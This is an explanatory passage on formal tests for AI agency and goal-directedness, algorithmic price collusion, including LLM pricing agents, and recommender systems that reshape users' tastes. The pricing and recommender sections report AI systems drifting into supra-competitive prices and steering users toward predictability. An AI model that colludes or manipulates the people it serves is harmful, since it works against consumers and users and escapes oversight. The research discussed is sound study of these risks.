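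Kenton and colleagues draw an arrow from the cheese's rule to the mouse's policy when changing the rule changes the policy. Within a run, the mouse chooses before it gets the cheese, so the arrow points from something later to something earlier. They compare this to Garrabrant's description of agents as ways for the future to influence the past. The mouse learned about the cheese on earlier runs, though, so this isn't the backwards causation that Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow wanted to keep out of science.

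### Wanting the cheese and wanting the square

The mouse responds to both the ice and the cheese's usual position, so it might want the cheese or just want to stand in a particular square. Kenton and colleagues separate ends from means by disconnecting a variable from everything it affects. For example, the experimenter could toss a coin to decide whether the mouse gets cheese, regardless of where it ends up. A mouse that only wants cheese would then stop adapting to the ice, which shows that its position was a means. Getting the cheese affects nothing else in this model, so there is nothing to disconnect. The mouse's response to the cheese's usual position therefore shows that it wants cheese for its own sake.

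They also check that the mouse responds because its choice has consequences. If the experimenter carries it to a random square regardless of what it chooses, it has no reason to change its policy when the cheese moves. By contrast, suppose a fan blows a dead leaf across the ice, always towards the side where the cheese usually is. Moving the cheese and the fan changes the leaf's direction, but the leaf would change direction even if its drifting affected nothing, so it is not making a decision.

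An arrow between two rules is "terminal" if it passes both tests. For the mouse, the arrow from the cheese's rule to the policy is terminal, but the arrow from the ice's rule is not.

### The discovery algorithm

The algorithm starts from a list of variables and their rules, without assuming which variables are decisions. To find out whether the cheese's rule affects the mouse's policy, the experimenter changes the cheese's rule, holds everything else fixed, and sees whether the policy changes. The experimenter repeats this for every ordered pair on the list, then applies the two tests to each arrow between rules. A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow runs into its rule, and something an agent wants for its own sake if a terminal arrow runs out of its rule. Decisions and goals connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent.

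This takes many experiments. The mouse example has three variables and three rules, and these six items make 30 ordered pairs. Even if each item had only two possible settings, each pair would need checking under 16 combinations of the other four, for up to 480 comparisons. In some of these, the mouse would have to relearn its policy from scratch.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the algorithm identifies every agent, decision and goal correctly, given five assumptions:

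- Agents choose as well as possible in every situation, including after any change of rule. They must therefore know about the change.
- An agent that has several equally good policies always picks the same one, so it never switches without a reason.
- Each agent can affect something it wants, and its decisions and goals form one connected group that it shares with no other agent.
- Only decisions have rules that respond for the sake of their consequences. This comes close to assuming the definition itself.
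- The experimenter can replace the rule for any variable with any other deterministic rule.

The assumption about separate groups excludes some ordinary cases. If a robot helps a person and both want the same outcome, the algorithm identifies one agent instead of two. It can also miss an agent. Suppose Ann's choice affects only Bob's reward, while Bob's choice affects Ann's reward. Ann might treat Bob well so that he adopts a policy of treating her well, but the algorithm classifies her choice as chance.

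Requiring agents to know about every change also makes a negative result hard to interpret. A mouse that doesn't switch may not want the cheese, or may not have noticed that the cheese moved. Language-model agents often fail to notice such changes. In 36.3 per cent of eligible episodes in *AdaExploreBench* (2026), they reported the same assessment before and after a change.

### An actor and a critic

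Kenton and colleagues apply the algorithm to a common design in reinforcement learning. One component, the actor, chooses actions. Another, the critic, predicts how much reward each action will bring. Training pushes the actor towards actions that the critic rates highly, and the critic towards minimising (r − y)², where y is the predicted reward and r is the actual reward.

Suppose pressing a red button gives a reward of 1 and pressing a blue button gives 0. The critic learns to predict these rewards, and the actor presses red. If the rewards swap, the critic's predictions change and the actor switches to blue. But if somebody freezes the critic before the swap, the actor keeps pressing red, because the rewards affect its policy only through the critic's predictions. The algorithm therefore finds two agents, an actor whose goal is high predictions from the critic and a critic whose goal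 is accurate predictions. Neither has reward itself as its goal, although the two together reliably pursue it.

The result shows that it would be a mistake, though an easy one, to draw the critic as the only agent and treat the actor as part of its environment. That diagram would imply that the system is only trying to predict the reward, not influence it. Kenton and colleagues credit the researcher Paul Christiano with raising this problem. They also consider it accurate to use a coarser diagram, with just the action, its result and the reward, which shows a single agent whose goal is reward.

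They gave no argument for moving to the coarser diagram. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, supply one by treating the coarser diagram as an abstraction of the detailed one. This roughly requires the simple model to predict correctly what happens when somebody changes the system it simplifies. "The pair presses whichever button is rewarded" meets this requirement if both components have time to adapt after the swap. It can't describe a critic that has stopped learning, so an engineer who wants to know what happens in that case still needs the detailed model.

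In Jørgensen and colleagues' framework, every variable is trivially an agent, since a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour. They therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour differs between at least two settings of the rules around it. They also prove that moving to a coarser description can't introduce this kind of agency where there was none. This presumably means that a group can't be such an agent unless something in it adapts, as both members of the reward-seeking pair do.

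### Thermostats, frozen policies and their makers

Suppose somebody rewires a heater so that it cools the room. When the room is cold, the thermostat turns the heater on, which makes the room colder, so the heater stays on. The thermostat doesn't change its policy in response, so it isn't an agent under this definition. But designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a thermostat that switched the other way. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the combination of the thermostat and the process that created it as an agent.

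They reach similar conclusions about programs that learn by reinforcement. Training in a different environment would have produced a different policy, so the training process is an agent. The finished policy generally isn't, because it is frozen. If two buttons in its game swap functions, it keeps pressing the old one. A frozen program with a memory can be an exception, since it might have learned during training to try both buttons and stay with the one that works. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) tests language-model agents for this sort of adaptation by changing their environment mid-task.

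Ashby's homeostat does better than the thermostat because its stepping switch can reverse a unit's response after someone reverses that unit's effect on the others. But the algorithm's guarantee doesn't cover the homeostat, because a random search may miss the best policy and may find a different policy each time.

A system can also change what it does without changing its policy, so good regulation alone doesn't pass the test. A thermostat runs its heater harder in a draughtier room while following the same rule. The people in Powers's tracking task moved their hands differently when he reprogrammed the handle, but they could also have been following a single rule throughout.

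A system that fails the test can still be competent or harmful. A frozen chess program, for example, will beat almost everybody as long as the pieces keep their usual moves.

Including the makers explains where the thermostat's goal came from, but it also makes the test very easy to pass. The makers of a doorstop would have cut a different wedge for a different door, so the doorstop and its makers together count as an agent too. Kenton and colleagues regard the need to look at the creation process as an insight, because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from it. That is plausible, but the creation process may be long over. A thermostat that has hung on a wall for thirty years keeps the room warm without its designers, and they won't adapt it if somebody rewires the heater.

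Including more of the loop in the model can also change which variable is identified as the goal. A company may care about warm rooms only because customers pay for them. If customers paid the same whatever the temperature, the company might stop adapting its designs to heaters. Warmth would then turn out to be a means to revenue, which is the goal. A model that leaves out revenue will give warmth as the goal, because the algorithm labels the last relevant variable in the model as the goal.

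Kenton and colleagues give a similar example with a thermometer. When the model includes the blueprint, the thermometer and the correctness of its readings, the blueprint is a decision and correctness is its goal. Leaving out the blueprint makes the thermometer the decision, while leaving out correctness instead makes the thermometer the goal. Abel and colleagues point to this dependence on a model's variables.

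The test therefore doesn't lead to one final goal, but we can still use it to choose between goals once the variables are fixed. If a model includes both the room's temperature and the heater's output, we can ask which of them the designers would have changed the thermostat to protect. If the designers were a company that closed long ago, we have to rely on guesswork or old documents. But when a training process produced the policy, an engineer can change the environment, retrain, and look at the new policy.

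### What counts as a rule

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, object that the algorithm's answer depends on how someone draws the diagram. Two of the four also worked on the 2022 paper. In their version of the example, the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, and the mouse sees where it is before moving. The algorithm finds no agent if the diagram contains only ordinary variables, but it finds one if some of them are designated as mechanisms, even though the causes and effects are the same. They say the 2022 paper never defines what makes a variable a mechanism.

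Some buildings send hot water through their pipes in winter and cold water through the same pipes in summer. Some thermostats for these buildings have a sensor on the pipe, so they open the valve in a cold room when the water is hot and in a warm room when the water is cold. Whether such a thermostat passes the test depends on how we classify the water's temperature. If we treat it as an ordinary input, the thermostat follows one fixed rule and fails. But we can also treat it as part of the rule by which the valve affects the room, and then the thermostat passes because it changes its policy when its actions have a different effect.

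Kenton and colleagues offer a partial answer based on repeated runs. A change counts as a change of rule if it lasts for many runs, but not if it occurs within a single run. The classification therefore depends on whether someone chooses to make one run of the thermostat last an hour or a year. If the runs are long, a system that adapts quickly will look like one with a fixed rule.

### A graded measure

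MacDermott and colleagues replace the yes-or-no verdict with a number, maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It measures how much better one can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by assuming that it acts at random. It needs no mechanism variables. For a policy π and a utility function U, which gives a numerical value to each outcome,

MEG = max over m of E[Σ (log m(D | I) − log(1/n))].

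The sum runs over the system's decisions. D is the action it takes, I is the information it has, and n is the number of available actions. E averages over what happens when the system follows π. Each m is a model of something that pursues U with some degree of success and is otherwise as random as possible. The formula uses whichever m predicts the system best, so an incompetent mouse can still score above zero.

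For a single decision, the model m gives each action a probability proportional to exp(β·u), where u is the action's expected utility and a higher β makes better actions more probable. Suppose the cheese is worth 1, missing it is worth −1, and the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best model has β = log 2, which gives going towards the cheese a probability of 2/(2 + ½), or 0.8. The average log probability it assigns to the mouse's actions is 0.8·log 0.8 + 0.2·log 0.2, or −0.50. Giving each action a probability of ½ would score log ½, or −0.69. MEG is the difference between the two scores, 0.19.

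| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | MEG |
|---|---|
| Always | 0.69 |
| 80 per cent of the time | 0.19 |
| Half the time | 0 |
| 20 per cent of the time | 0.19 |
| Never | 0.69 |

A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always finds it, because β may be negative. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that neither result is likely to be an accident. For anyone who dislikes it, they suggest making the score negative for any policy that does worse than chance.

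MEG describes behaviour only in the conditions where it was measured. On the ice, with the cheese usually on the right, a mouse that always chooses right and the wind-up toy both score 0.69. Suppose instead that the cheese is usually on the right in half the trials and usually on the left in the others, and the mouse knows which kind of trial it is in. If one model has to cover both kinds, the mouse still scores 0.69 but the toy scores 0, because any β that predicts the toy better in one kind of trial predicts it worse in the other. Changing the rule therefore helps the graded measure for the same reason that it helps the causal definition. MacDermott and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches but leave this to future work.

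The researchers tried the measure on a simulated agent that crosses a four-by-ten grid with a cliff along the top edge and a wind that sometimes blows it upwards. When only one square counted as the goal, the best policy scored 37.8. With three goal squares it scored 16.8, because success at an easier task is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it. The researchers also used a neural network to find the utility function that best explained the behaviour, and those scores stayed between about 32 and 35. The policy went to the nearest goal squares, so it behaved just like a policy with only those squares as goals. Blocking them would show whether the agent also had the other squares as goals.

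The same paper proves that if an agent's choice affects the cheese only through the square where the agent ends up, the agent will score at least as high for wanting to be in certain squares as for wanting the cheese. MEG can therefore mislead about which is the means and which is the end. Kenton and colleagues' test can separate the two by disconnecting the square from the cheese. With enough utility functions to choose from, any deterministic policy also counts as perfectly directed towards performing its own actions, much as in McGregor and colleagues' doom world. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by leaving the actions out of the outcomes that the utility function may depend on. They call MEG a measure of the evidence that the chosen variables provide, so a low score may only mean that nobody included the right variable.

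A low score may also reflect a lack of ability. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore compares a model's performance with what it could achieve if it fully used its capabilities, on a scale where 1 is full goal-directedness and 0 is random performance.

### Which cheese?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Their technical counterexamples are the weakest part of their case. They point out that if there is no cheese, a mouse looking for it is indistinguishable from one wandering about, and that if the cheese is a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, every policy succeeds equally. In both cases, the best model of a cheese-seeking mouse predicts its moves no better than a coin toss, so every policy has a MEG of zero. Zero is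 the right answer for a measure of evidence, because a mouse's behavior gives no evidence about whether it wants the cheese when it can't affect the outcome.

They also describe two mice that choose at the same moment, each taking account of the other's choice, which puts a loop into a diagram that can't contain one. They conclude that modelling mutual influence between agents makes the measurement computationally intractable. The number of strategies grows very quickly in large games, but the diagrams of Kenton and colleagues already allow loops between policies, as long as the moves within a single run don't form one. Each mouse can adapt to the other's habits over many runs without either seeing a move in advance.

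A more serious problem is that goals can always be more specific. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, one brand of mozzarella, or something to stop its hunger. It may also be searching for something yellow without knowing that the yellow thing is cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard take this last case to show that a goal need not lie entirely inside the agent. They argue that measuring goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits a system.

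Their examples support the weaker conclusion that replacing the cheese with yellow rubber, or cheddar with mozzarella, can rule out some of the mouse's possible goals, whatever the experimenter hoped to find. No finite number of replacements will rule out all of them, and a replacement is informative only if the mouse can tell the difference. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that gaps between an agent's internal model and its environment also limit what anyone can infer about its goals. A mouse that runs to yellow rubber may want yellow things, or it may want cheese and have poor eyesight. Letting it bite the rubber and then offering the rubber again would help distinguish the two.

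## Two pricing programs on a marketplace

When a shop sets a price, a rival may respond, and the response changes what the first shop should charge next. When programs set both prices, each program is part of the other's environment, and the two can arrive at a price that neither owner wanted.

### The book about flies

In the spring of 2011, a researcher in the Berkeley biologist Michael Eisen's lab looked on Amazon for a spare copy of *The Making of a Fly*, a standard work from 1992 that was out of print. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91 (Eisen 2011, *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*). The other cost $2,198,177.95, according to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*.

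Eisen watched the page and worked out the rules. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price to 0.9983 times the price of a seller called bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook raised its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. If b is bordeebook's price, one full round gives

b′ = 1.270589 × 0.9983 × b ≈ 1.2684·b.

Two rounds raise $2,198,177.95 to within a dollar of the $3,536,675.57 that Eisen saw the next day. Eight more rounds lead to the peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The total of ten rounds fits January Magazine's *The 23 Million Dollar Book* (2011), in which Eisen follows the prices from 8 to 18 April.

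Nobody recorded the start of the climb, but the multipliers can be used to estimate how long it could have taken. The table starts from $134.97, the price bordeebook charged after the spiral ended.

| Rounds | bordeebook's price |
|---|---|
| 0 | $135 |
| 10 | $1,455 |
| 20 | $15,700 |
| 30 | $169,000 |
| 40 | $1.8 million |
| 50 | $19.7 million |

The number of rounds from $134.97 to the peak is log(23,698,655.93/134.97)/log(1.2684), or about 51. At one round a day, the climb would have begun in late February. Starting from $35.54 would add only about six rounds, since the price doubled roughly every three days.

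This is positive feedback, and it depends on the product of the two multipliers, just as the homeostat's stability depended on the product of two connections. If profnath had undercut by more than about 21 per cent, the product would have been below 1 and the prices would have fallen towards zero. Unless the product is exactly 1, both rules can hold at once only when both prices are zero, so one seller or the other always had to change its price.

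Each rule makes sense by itself. Profnath presumably had a new copy and wanted to price it slightly below every other new copy. Eisen guessed that bordeebook didn't have the book. It had many good reviews, so some customers might pay extra to buy from it, and it would then have to buy the book from another seller. A price 27 per cent above the competitor's would cover that cost. These aims are guesses, but it is hard to think of any aim that would lead a bookseller to ask for 23 million dollars.

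On 19 April, profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon followed to $134.97. The drop served as a rough version of the test for the controlled variable, because bordeebook's program restored the ratio between the prices but let the prices themselves fall by a factor of more than 100,000. Each program controlled a ratio, and the price level was a by-product of the two.

The price then started to rise again. Anderson (2011), in *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*, found it at $237.19 on 23 April. The old rules would have raised bordeebook's price from $134.97 to $171, $217 and then $275, skipping $237.19, so somebody may have changed a rule or reset a price again.

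### Programs that learn what to charge

The booksellers' programs followed fixed rules. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, studied programs that learn their own. They simulated a market with two firms, each with a program that used Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning. The program keeps a table of estimates of long-run profit, one for each price in each situation. After charging price a in situation s and earning a profit π, it updates one entry:

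Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)·Q(s, a) + α·[π + γ·max Q(s′, a′)].

Here s′ is the next situation, and the maximum is over the prices a′ the program could charge in it. The learning rate α sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and γ, which makes later profits count for less, was 0.95. A situation consisted of the two prices from the previous period, so with 15 possible prices there were 225 situations and 3,375 entries in each table.

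The programs began by choosing prices at random and gradually shifted to those with the highest estimates. They had no prior information about the market and couldn't communicate. A run ended when neither program's highest-rated prices had changed for 100,000 periods. Runs lasted from about 400,000 periods to several million.

Each item costs 1 to make. From the demand formula in the paper, one can calculate that the competitive price, at which neither firm could gain by changing its own price for one period, is about 1.47. Each firm then earns 0.22 a period. A monopolist who owned both firms would charge about 1.92 and earn 0.34 from each. Calvano and colleagues measure the result on a scale between these two profits:

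Δ = (π̄ − π_N)/(π_M − π_N),

where π̄ is the average profit per firm after learning, π_N is the competitive profit and π_M the monopoly profit. Δ was between 70 and 90 per cent at every combination of learning rate and exploration in their main experiment. A Δ of 85 per cent corresponds to a profit of about 0.32.

Such prices can last if a price cut leads to a period of competitive pricing. If both firms charge 1.92, one can cut its price to 1.66 and earn 0.41 for a period instead of 0.34. But if both then charge the competitive price for one period, the firm that cut loses about 0.11, more than it gained. A program that accounts for this response earns more by leaving its price alone.

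To find out whether the programs had learned to respond in this way, Calvano and colleagues forced one of them to cut its price. The other temporarily lowered its own price, and then both gradually returned to their old prices. This matters because many economists call high prices collusion only when such rewards and punishments sustain them. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) uses a looser definition, which covers any outcome above the competitive level that learning or AI-based programs produce without people having designed them to collude. That definition is easier to apply, but it leaves open whether the programs are aiming at anything.

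### When the price comes back

A price can recover from a push for much simpler reasons than control, even though the recovery makes the price look like a controlled variable and the pair of programs look like its controller. Suppose bordeebook's program had been capped at $200. The spiral would have stopped there, with profnath at $199.66. If profnath had then cut its price to $106.23, bordeebook would have charged $135, then $171, then $200 again. The price would have recovered after every cut, although neither program punishes anything and nobody chose $200 as a price to defend.

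A temporary price cut by the rival isn't conclusive either, because learning alone can produce one. Take two programs that can charge only 1.92 ("high") or 1.47 ("low"). Neither takes past prices or future profits into account. Each keeps an estimate of the profit from each price and always charges the price with the higher estimate. After each period, it moves its estimate for the price it just charged halfway towards the profit it earned. Each firm earns 0.34 if both prices are high and 0.22 if both are low. If only one price is low, the firm charging it earns 0.37 and the other earns 0.12.

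Somebody now forces firm A to charge the low price for one period. The estimates are those after each period's update.

| Period | A charges | B charges | A's estimates (high, low) | B's estimates (high, low) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | high | high | 0.34, 0.25 | 0.34, 0.25 |
| 1 (forced) | low | high | 0.34, 0.31 | 0.23, 0.25 |
| 2 | high | low | 0.23, 0.31 | 0.23, 0.31 |
| 3 | low | low | 0.23, 0.27 | 0.23, 0.27 |
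| 6 | low | low | 0.23, 0.226 | 0.23, 0.226 |
| 7 | high | high | 0.29, 0.226 | 0.29, 0.226 |

Each program charges the low price until its estimate of that price's value falls below its estimate for the high price, which is old and only partly corrected. From the outside, this looks like a price cut, a spell of retaliation and a return to cooperation. But neither program has learned that a cut will bring a response, because neither can represent one. They also never find out that cutting is profitable as long as the other firm keeps its price unchanged, because they have stopped experimenting.

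This is the main objection to reading collusion into such simulations, and it has some support. Calvano and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Waltman and Kaymak, in which programs chose quantities instead of prices. The programs restricted output even more when they had no memory and gave no weight to future profits, so the restriction can't have depended on avoiding later punishment. Others have called such results "collusion by mistake".

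The objection works less well against the 2020 simulations. The strategies in those simulations had stopped changing and depend on the last period's prices, so the programs can respond to a price cut even with learning switched off. In the small example, switching off learning would leave firm B at the high price. Calvano and colleagues also ran programs without memory, and these earned only slightly more than the spacing of the 15 prices would explain. When they lowered γ to 0.35, Δ fell from over 80 per cent to 16 per cent, and the spacing could account for about 12 points of that. Δ rose slightly again at still lower values of γ. They think this is because γ also affects the effective speed of learning, so their results aren't entirely free of artefacts.

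They also calculated how much each program could have gained by changing its strategy while the other kept its own. In one setting they examined closely, neither could have gained anything in about half of the runs, and the average shortfall was 0.2 per cent. Against a rival that never responds, cutting the price from 1.92 to 1.66 would raise a period's profit by more than 20 per cent, so the shortfall would be much larger if the programs kept prices high only because they hadn't learned that a lower price was more profitable. But a program's strategy was very rarely the best response in every situation that normally never arises, so the punishments weren't perfectly calculated threats.

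Even if the punishment is real, it protects the high price only indirectly, by making it unprofitable for either program to cut its price. A thermostat counteracts a drop in temperature by adding heat, whereas a program responds to the other's price cut by cutting its own price, which at first moves the average price further from its old level.

Each program's own goal is easier to establish. Its update rule refers only to its own profit, and the high prices mostly disappear when the program has no memory or places no value on the future. By the standard of the mouse experiments, high prices are a means to profit. Describing the pair as if it aimed at high prices is still useful if that predicts what happens when the market changes, and to some extent it does. When Calvano and colleagues gave the firms different costs or demand, or made demand uncertain, programs trained in those markets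 still settled on prices well above competitive levels.

A further experiment could distinguish the pair's apparent goal from those of its members. If one firm's costs were much higher than the other's, a monopolist who owned both would steer most customers to the cheaper firm. A pair that pursued joint profit would do the same, even if this reduced the expensive firm's profit. Two programs that each pursued their own profit would have no reason to do this, unless the favoured program could reward the other.

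### Petrol stations and language models

No shop can wait 400,000 days for its software to learn, but there is some evidence from real markets. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024) studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available around 2017. In places with two competing stations, margins rose when both had adopted the software, but not when only one had. That is what one would expect if the effect comes from the loop between two programs, not from how well one program sets prices. But the researchers had to infer adoption from changes in how stations set prices, and they couldn't force a price cut to see what followed.

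Language models don't need the long training period because they are already trained. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, revised August 2026), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put them in nearly the same market that Calvano and colleagues used. In each of 300 periods, the model for each firm received the recent prices, its own sales and profits, and its notes from the previous period. It had its costs but not the demand formula. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and didn't suggest collusion, and it could communicate with the other firm only through prices.

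Fish and colleagues compared two sets of instructions, with 21 runs of each, using a version of GPT-4. The first repeated that the model shouldn't undermine profitability. The second said that charging less than the competitor usually sells more of the product. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to much higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price, and to profits close to the monopoly level. The researchers report that their findings also hold for GPT-5.2, a much newer model.

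In these runs, after one firm lowers its price, the other tends to lower its own, and the effect fades over several periods. This happened in ordinary play rather than after a forced cut, so it is weaker evidence of punishment than the 2020 test. Fish and colleagues also rewound the runs to various early periods and replaced a model's notes with a single sentence about avoiding price wars, taken from another run. The model then set substantially higher prices. Sentences about undercutting had the opposite effect, so erasing the old notes doesn't fully explain the result.

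The notes therefore affect the prices, and people can read them, unlike a table of 3,375 numbers. It is less clear how much of the pricing they explain. Of 88,419 sentences in the models' plans, only 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one, so Fish and colleagues call concern about price wars a contributing factor. A model could also avoid a price war while charging modest prices, so avoiding one is a different goal from keeping prices high.

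Collusion can also take forms that a test of a single price would miss. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language models chose how much of each of several goods to produce and ended up dividing the markets among themselves. Testing Powers's cursors one at a time had the same weakness.

### What the law looks for

Competition law typically looks for an agreement between competitors, and high prices alone don't prove one. This requirement is easy to apply when people have agreed and software merely carries out the plan. In 2015, a man who sold posters on Amazon's marketplace pleaded guilty in the United States to fixing prices with other sellers, who had used pricing programs to keep to their agreement.

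It is harder to say whose goal is being pursued when competitors share pricing software. In 2024, the US Department of Justice sued RealPage, a company whose software recommends rents, alleging that competing landlords supplied it with confidential data. A settlement proposed in November 2025 would restrict the use of such data. In another case, also in 2025, a federal appeals court held that hotels on the Las Vegas Strip had not restrained trade merely by each licensing the same pricing software.

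Pricing programs may learn separately to keep prices high, without any agreement for regulators to find. Calvano and colleagues warn that such collusion would defy current policy. Regulators can still ask a company what it knew about its software. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a Justice Department official, who said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." But knowing the instructions may not be enough. In the runs with the highest prices, the only goal in the instructions was long-run profit, and price wars came up only in notes the model later wrote to itself.

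## A recommender system and its users

A video site has room on a visitor's home page for only a few of its videos. It typically chooses them with a recommender system, a program that predicts how likely the visitor is to click on each video and puts the likeliest at the top. Visitors can click only on what they see, and their clicks become training data for the next version of the predictor. Each pricing program's environment was another program, but a recommender's environment is mostly people. What they watch may change what they like, so the recommender may change the tastes it is supposed to measure.

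### Predictions that change what they predict

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to forecast. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A prediction can also make the predicted outcome less likely. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, point out that drivers who hear that a road is clear will switch to it and fill it up.

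The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible because publishing a forecast changes the economy. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a published forecast can still come true if the outcome varies continuously with it. An unbroken curve of outcomes plotted against forecasts must somewhere cross the line where the two are equal.

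In the 2020 framework, θ stands for the adjustable numbers in a predictor, and D(θ) for the data that people produce once that predictor is in use. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures the predictor's error on a data point z. The average error after deployment is the performative risk,

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

θ appears twice because the predictor makes the predictions and also shapes the data. Engineers usually deal with changing data by retraining. They collect data under the current predictor, fit a new one, put it into use and start again. A predictor is performatively stable if retraining on its own data gives the same predictor back. It is performatively optimal if no other predictor would have a lower error on the data that it would itself produce.

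Suppose a site makes a single prediction x, from 0 to 4, of how much its users like long videos, and shows more long videos the higher x is. The average of the users' tastes becomes 1 + 0.5x, and the variance becomes 4 − x. The expected squared error is the squared difference between x and the average, plus the variance.

| Prediction | Average taste | Variance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
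| 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 3 | 3.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

For any fixed group of users, the best prediction is their average taste. Retraining from 0 therefore gives 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and settles at 2, with an error of 2. But the error over the whole loop is

PR(x) = (1 − 0.5x)² + 4 − x = 5 − 2x + 0.25x²,

which is lowest at x = 4, where it is 1. A prediction of 4 is wrong about every user, since they all have a taste of 3. It does better than 2 because it has made them all the same.

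Nobody could learn this from the data at the stable point. Among users whose tastes have adapted to a prediction of 2, predicting 4 would give an error of 6. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers for this reason. They also split the performative risk into two parts. If φ is the current predictor and θ a new one,

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The first term is the new predictor's error on people as they are now, and lowering it is what they call "learning". The term in brackets is the change in error from changing the people, which they call "steering". In the move from 2 to 4, the first term is 6 and the second is −5.

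The shrinking variance is an assumption here, but something similar is always true of yes-or-no outcomes such as clicks. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin. For clicks, suppose the chance of a click is 70 per cent plus a quarter of the amount by which the prediction exceeds 50 per cent. Retraining settles on a prediction of about 77 per cent, which is also the true chance. Predicting 90 per cent gives the lowest squared error, even though the true chance is then 80 per cent, because a likely click is easier to predict than one with nearly even odds.

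Retraining doesn't always converge. In the example with long videos, each round of retraining halves the distance to 2 because the average taste moves by half a point for each point of prediction. If it moved by more than a point for each point of prediction, each round would end further from 2. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the loss is smooth and curved enough, and people respond weakly enough compared with that curvature. In one of their counterexamples, the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is above one half and 1 whenever it is below, so retraining alternates between predicting 0 and 1 forever. Their basic framework assumes that the same predictor always produces the same data, which leaves out lasting effects of what users saw before.

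### One loss and two attributions

The system that settles at 2 is well described as predicting what people like, and the one that picks 4 is well described as making people predictable. Both minimise squared error, so the loss function alone doesn't determine which description is right. That also depends on whether the procedure treats the users as fixed.

A test like the one Kenton and colleagues applied to the mouse can distinguish the two systems. Suppose higher predictions now make users more varied instead of less, so that the variance is 4 + x. The average taste is the same as before, so retraining still settles at 2. The error over the whole loop becomes 5 + 0.25x², and a system that minimises it lowers its prediction from 4 to 0. Only this system adapts to how its predictions affect the variety of users. In the original case, someone who watched the retrained system go from 0 to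 2 while the variance fell from 4 to 2 might well have thought that it was trying to make people alike.

The people who choose the loss may not want accuracy. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) separates accuracy from the wish to influence an outcome, using the example of a prediction that someone will fall ill. If the prediction leads to treatment that keeps them well, it has been useful even though it turned out wrong. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that social events can always be predicted accurately and efficiently, however the predictions affect the data, but that these predictions are often undesirable.

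*Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) notes that a loss can also encode a preference for certain outcomes, and that finding the optimum over the whole loop is hard. Existing methods needed strong assumptions about how people respond. An ordinary recommender is therefore unlikely to calculate a prediction like 4, but it might reach one by trial and selection.

### Selecting among short-sighted learners

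Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied learners that improve their scores by changing their own future inputs. They say that an incentive to do this is present whenever doing it would raise performance, but hidden if the learner doesn't act on it. They built two small tests to see what makes a learner start acting on a hidden incentive.

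In the first, the learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for the second number, the first will be exactly zero in the next round. If both numbers otherwise have a variance of 1, always guessing zero for both gives an average total squared error of 2 per round, while always guessing zero for the first and just over 0.5 for the second gives about 1.25.

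The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous move. The table gives its reward.

| Previous move | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always gains half a point now and loses one point in the next round. The researchers set the learner to count only the current reward, so it should always defect, and it passes the test if it does.

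Ordinary learners almost always passed both tests. The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. When populations were large and copying was frequent, learners often failed, although each still trained on current reward alone. The outer loop could favour cooperation even when it compared rewards from a single round, because a learner that habitually cooperates scores 0 and one that habitually defects scores −½.

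To check this explanation, Krueger and colleagues kept moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that each learner's cooperation benefited a different learner. This reduced cooperation, which counted as failure, to nearly the level of ordinary learners. With only ten learners and the shortest interval, cooperation still occurred up to 20 per cent of the time.

Q-learning, the method behind the simulated pricing programs, sometimes failed without any outer loop. In 10 of 30 runs, a learner that counted only current reward mostly cooperated. It seldom changed its move, so most of its experience of each move came after a round in which it had made the same move. This made cooperation look better than it was. The learner cooperated this way only from a special starting point, which included an invented memory of a bad round. Without that starting point, it always defected.

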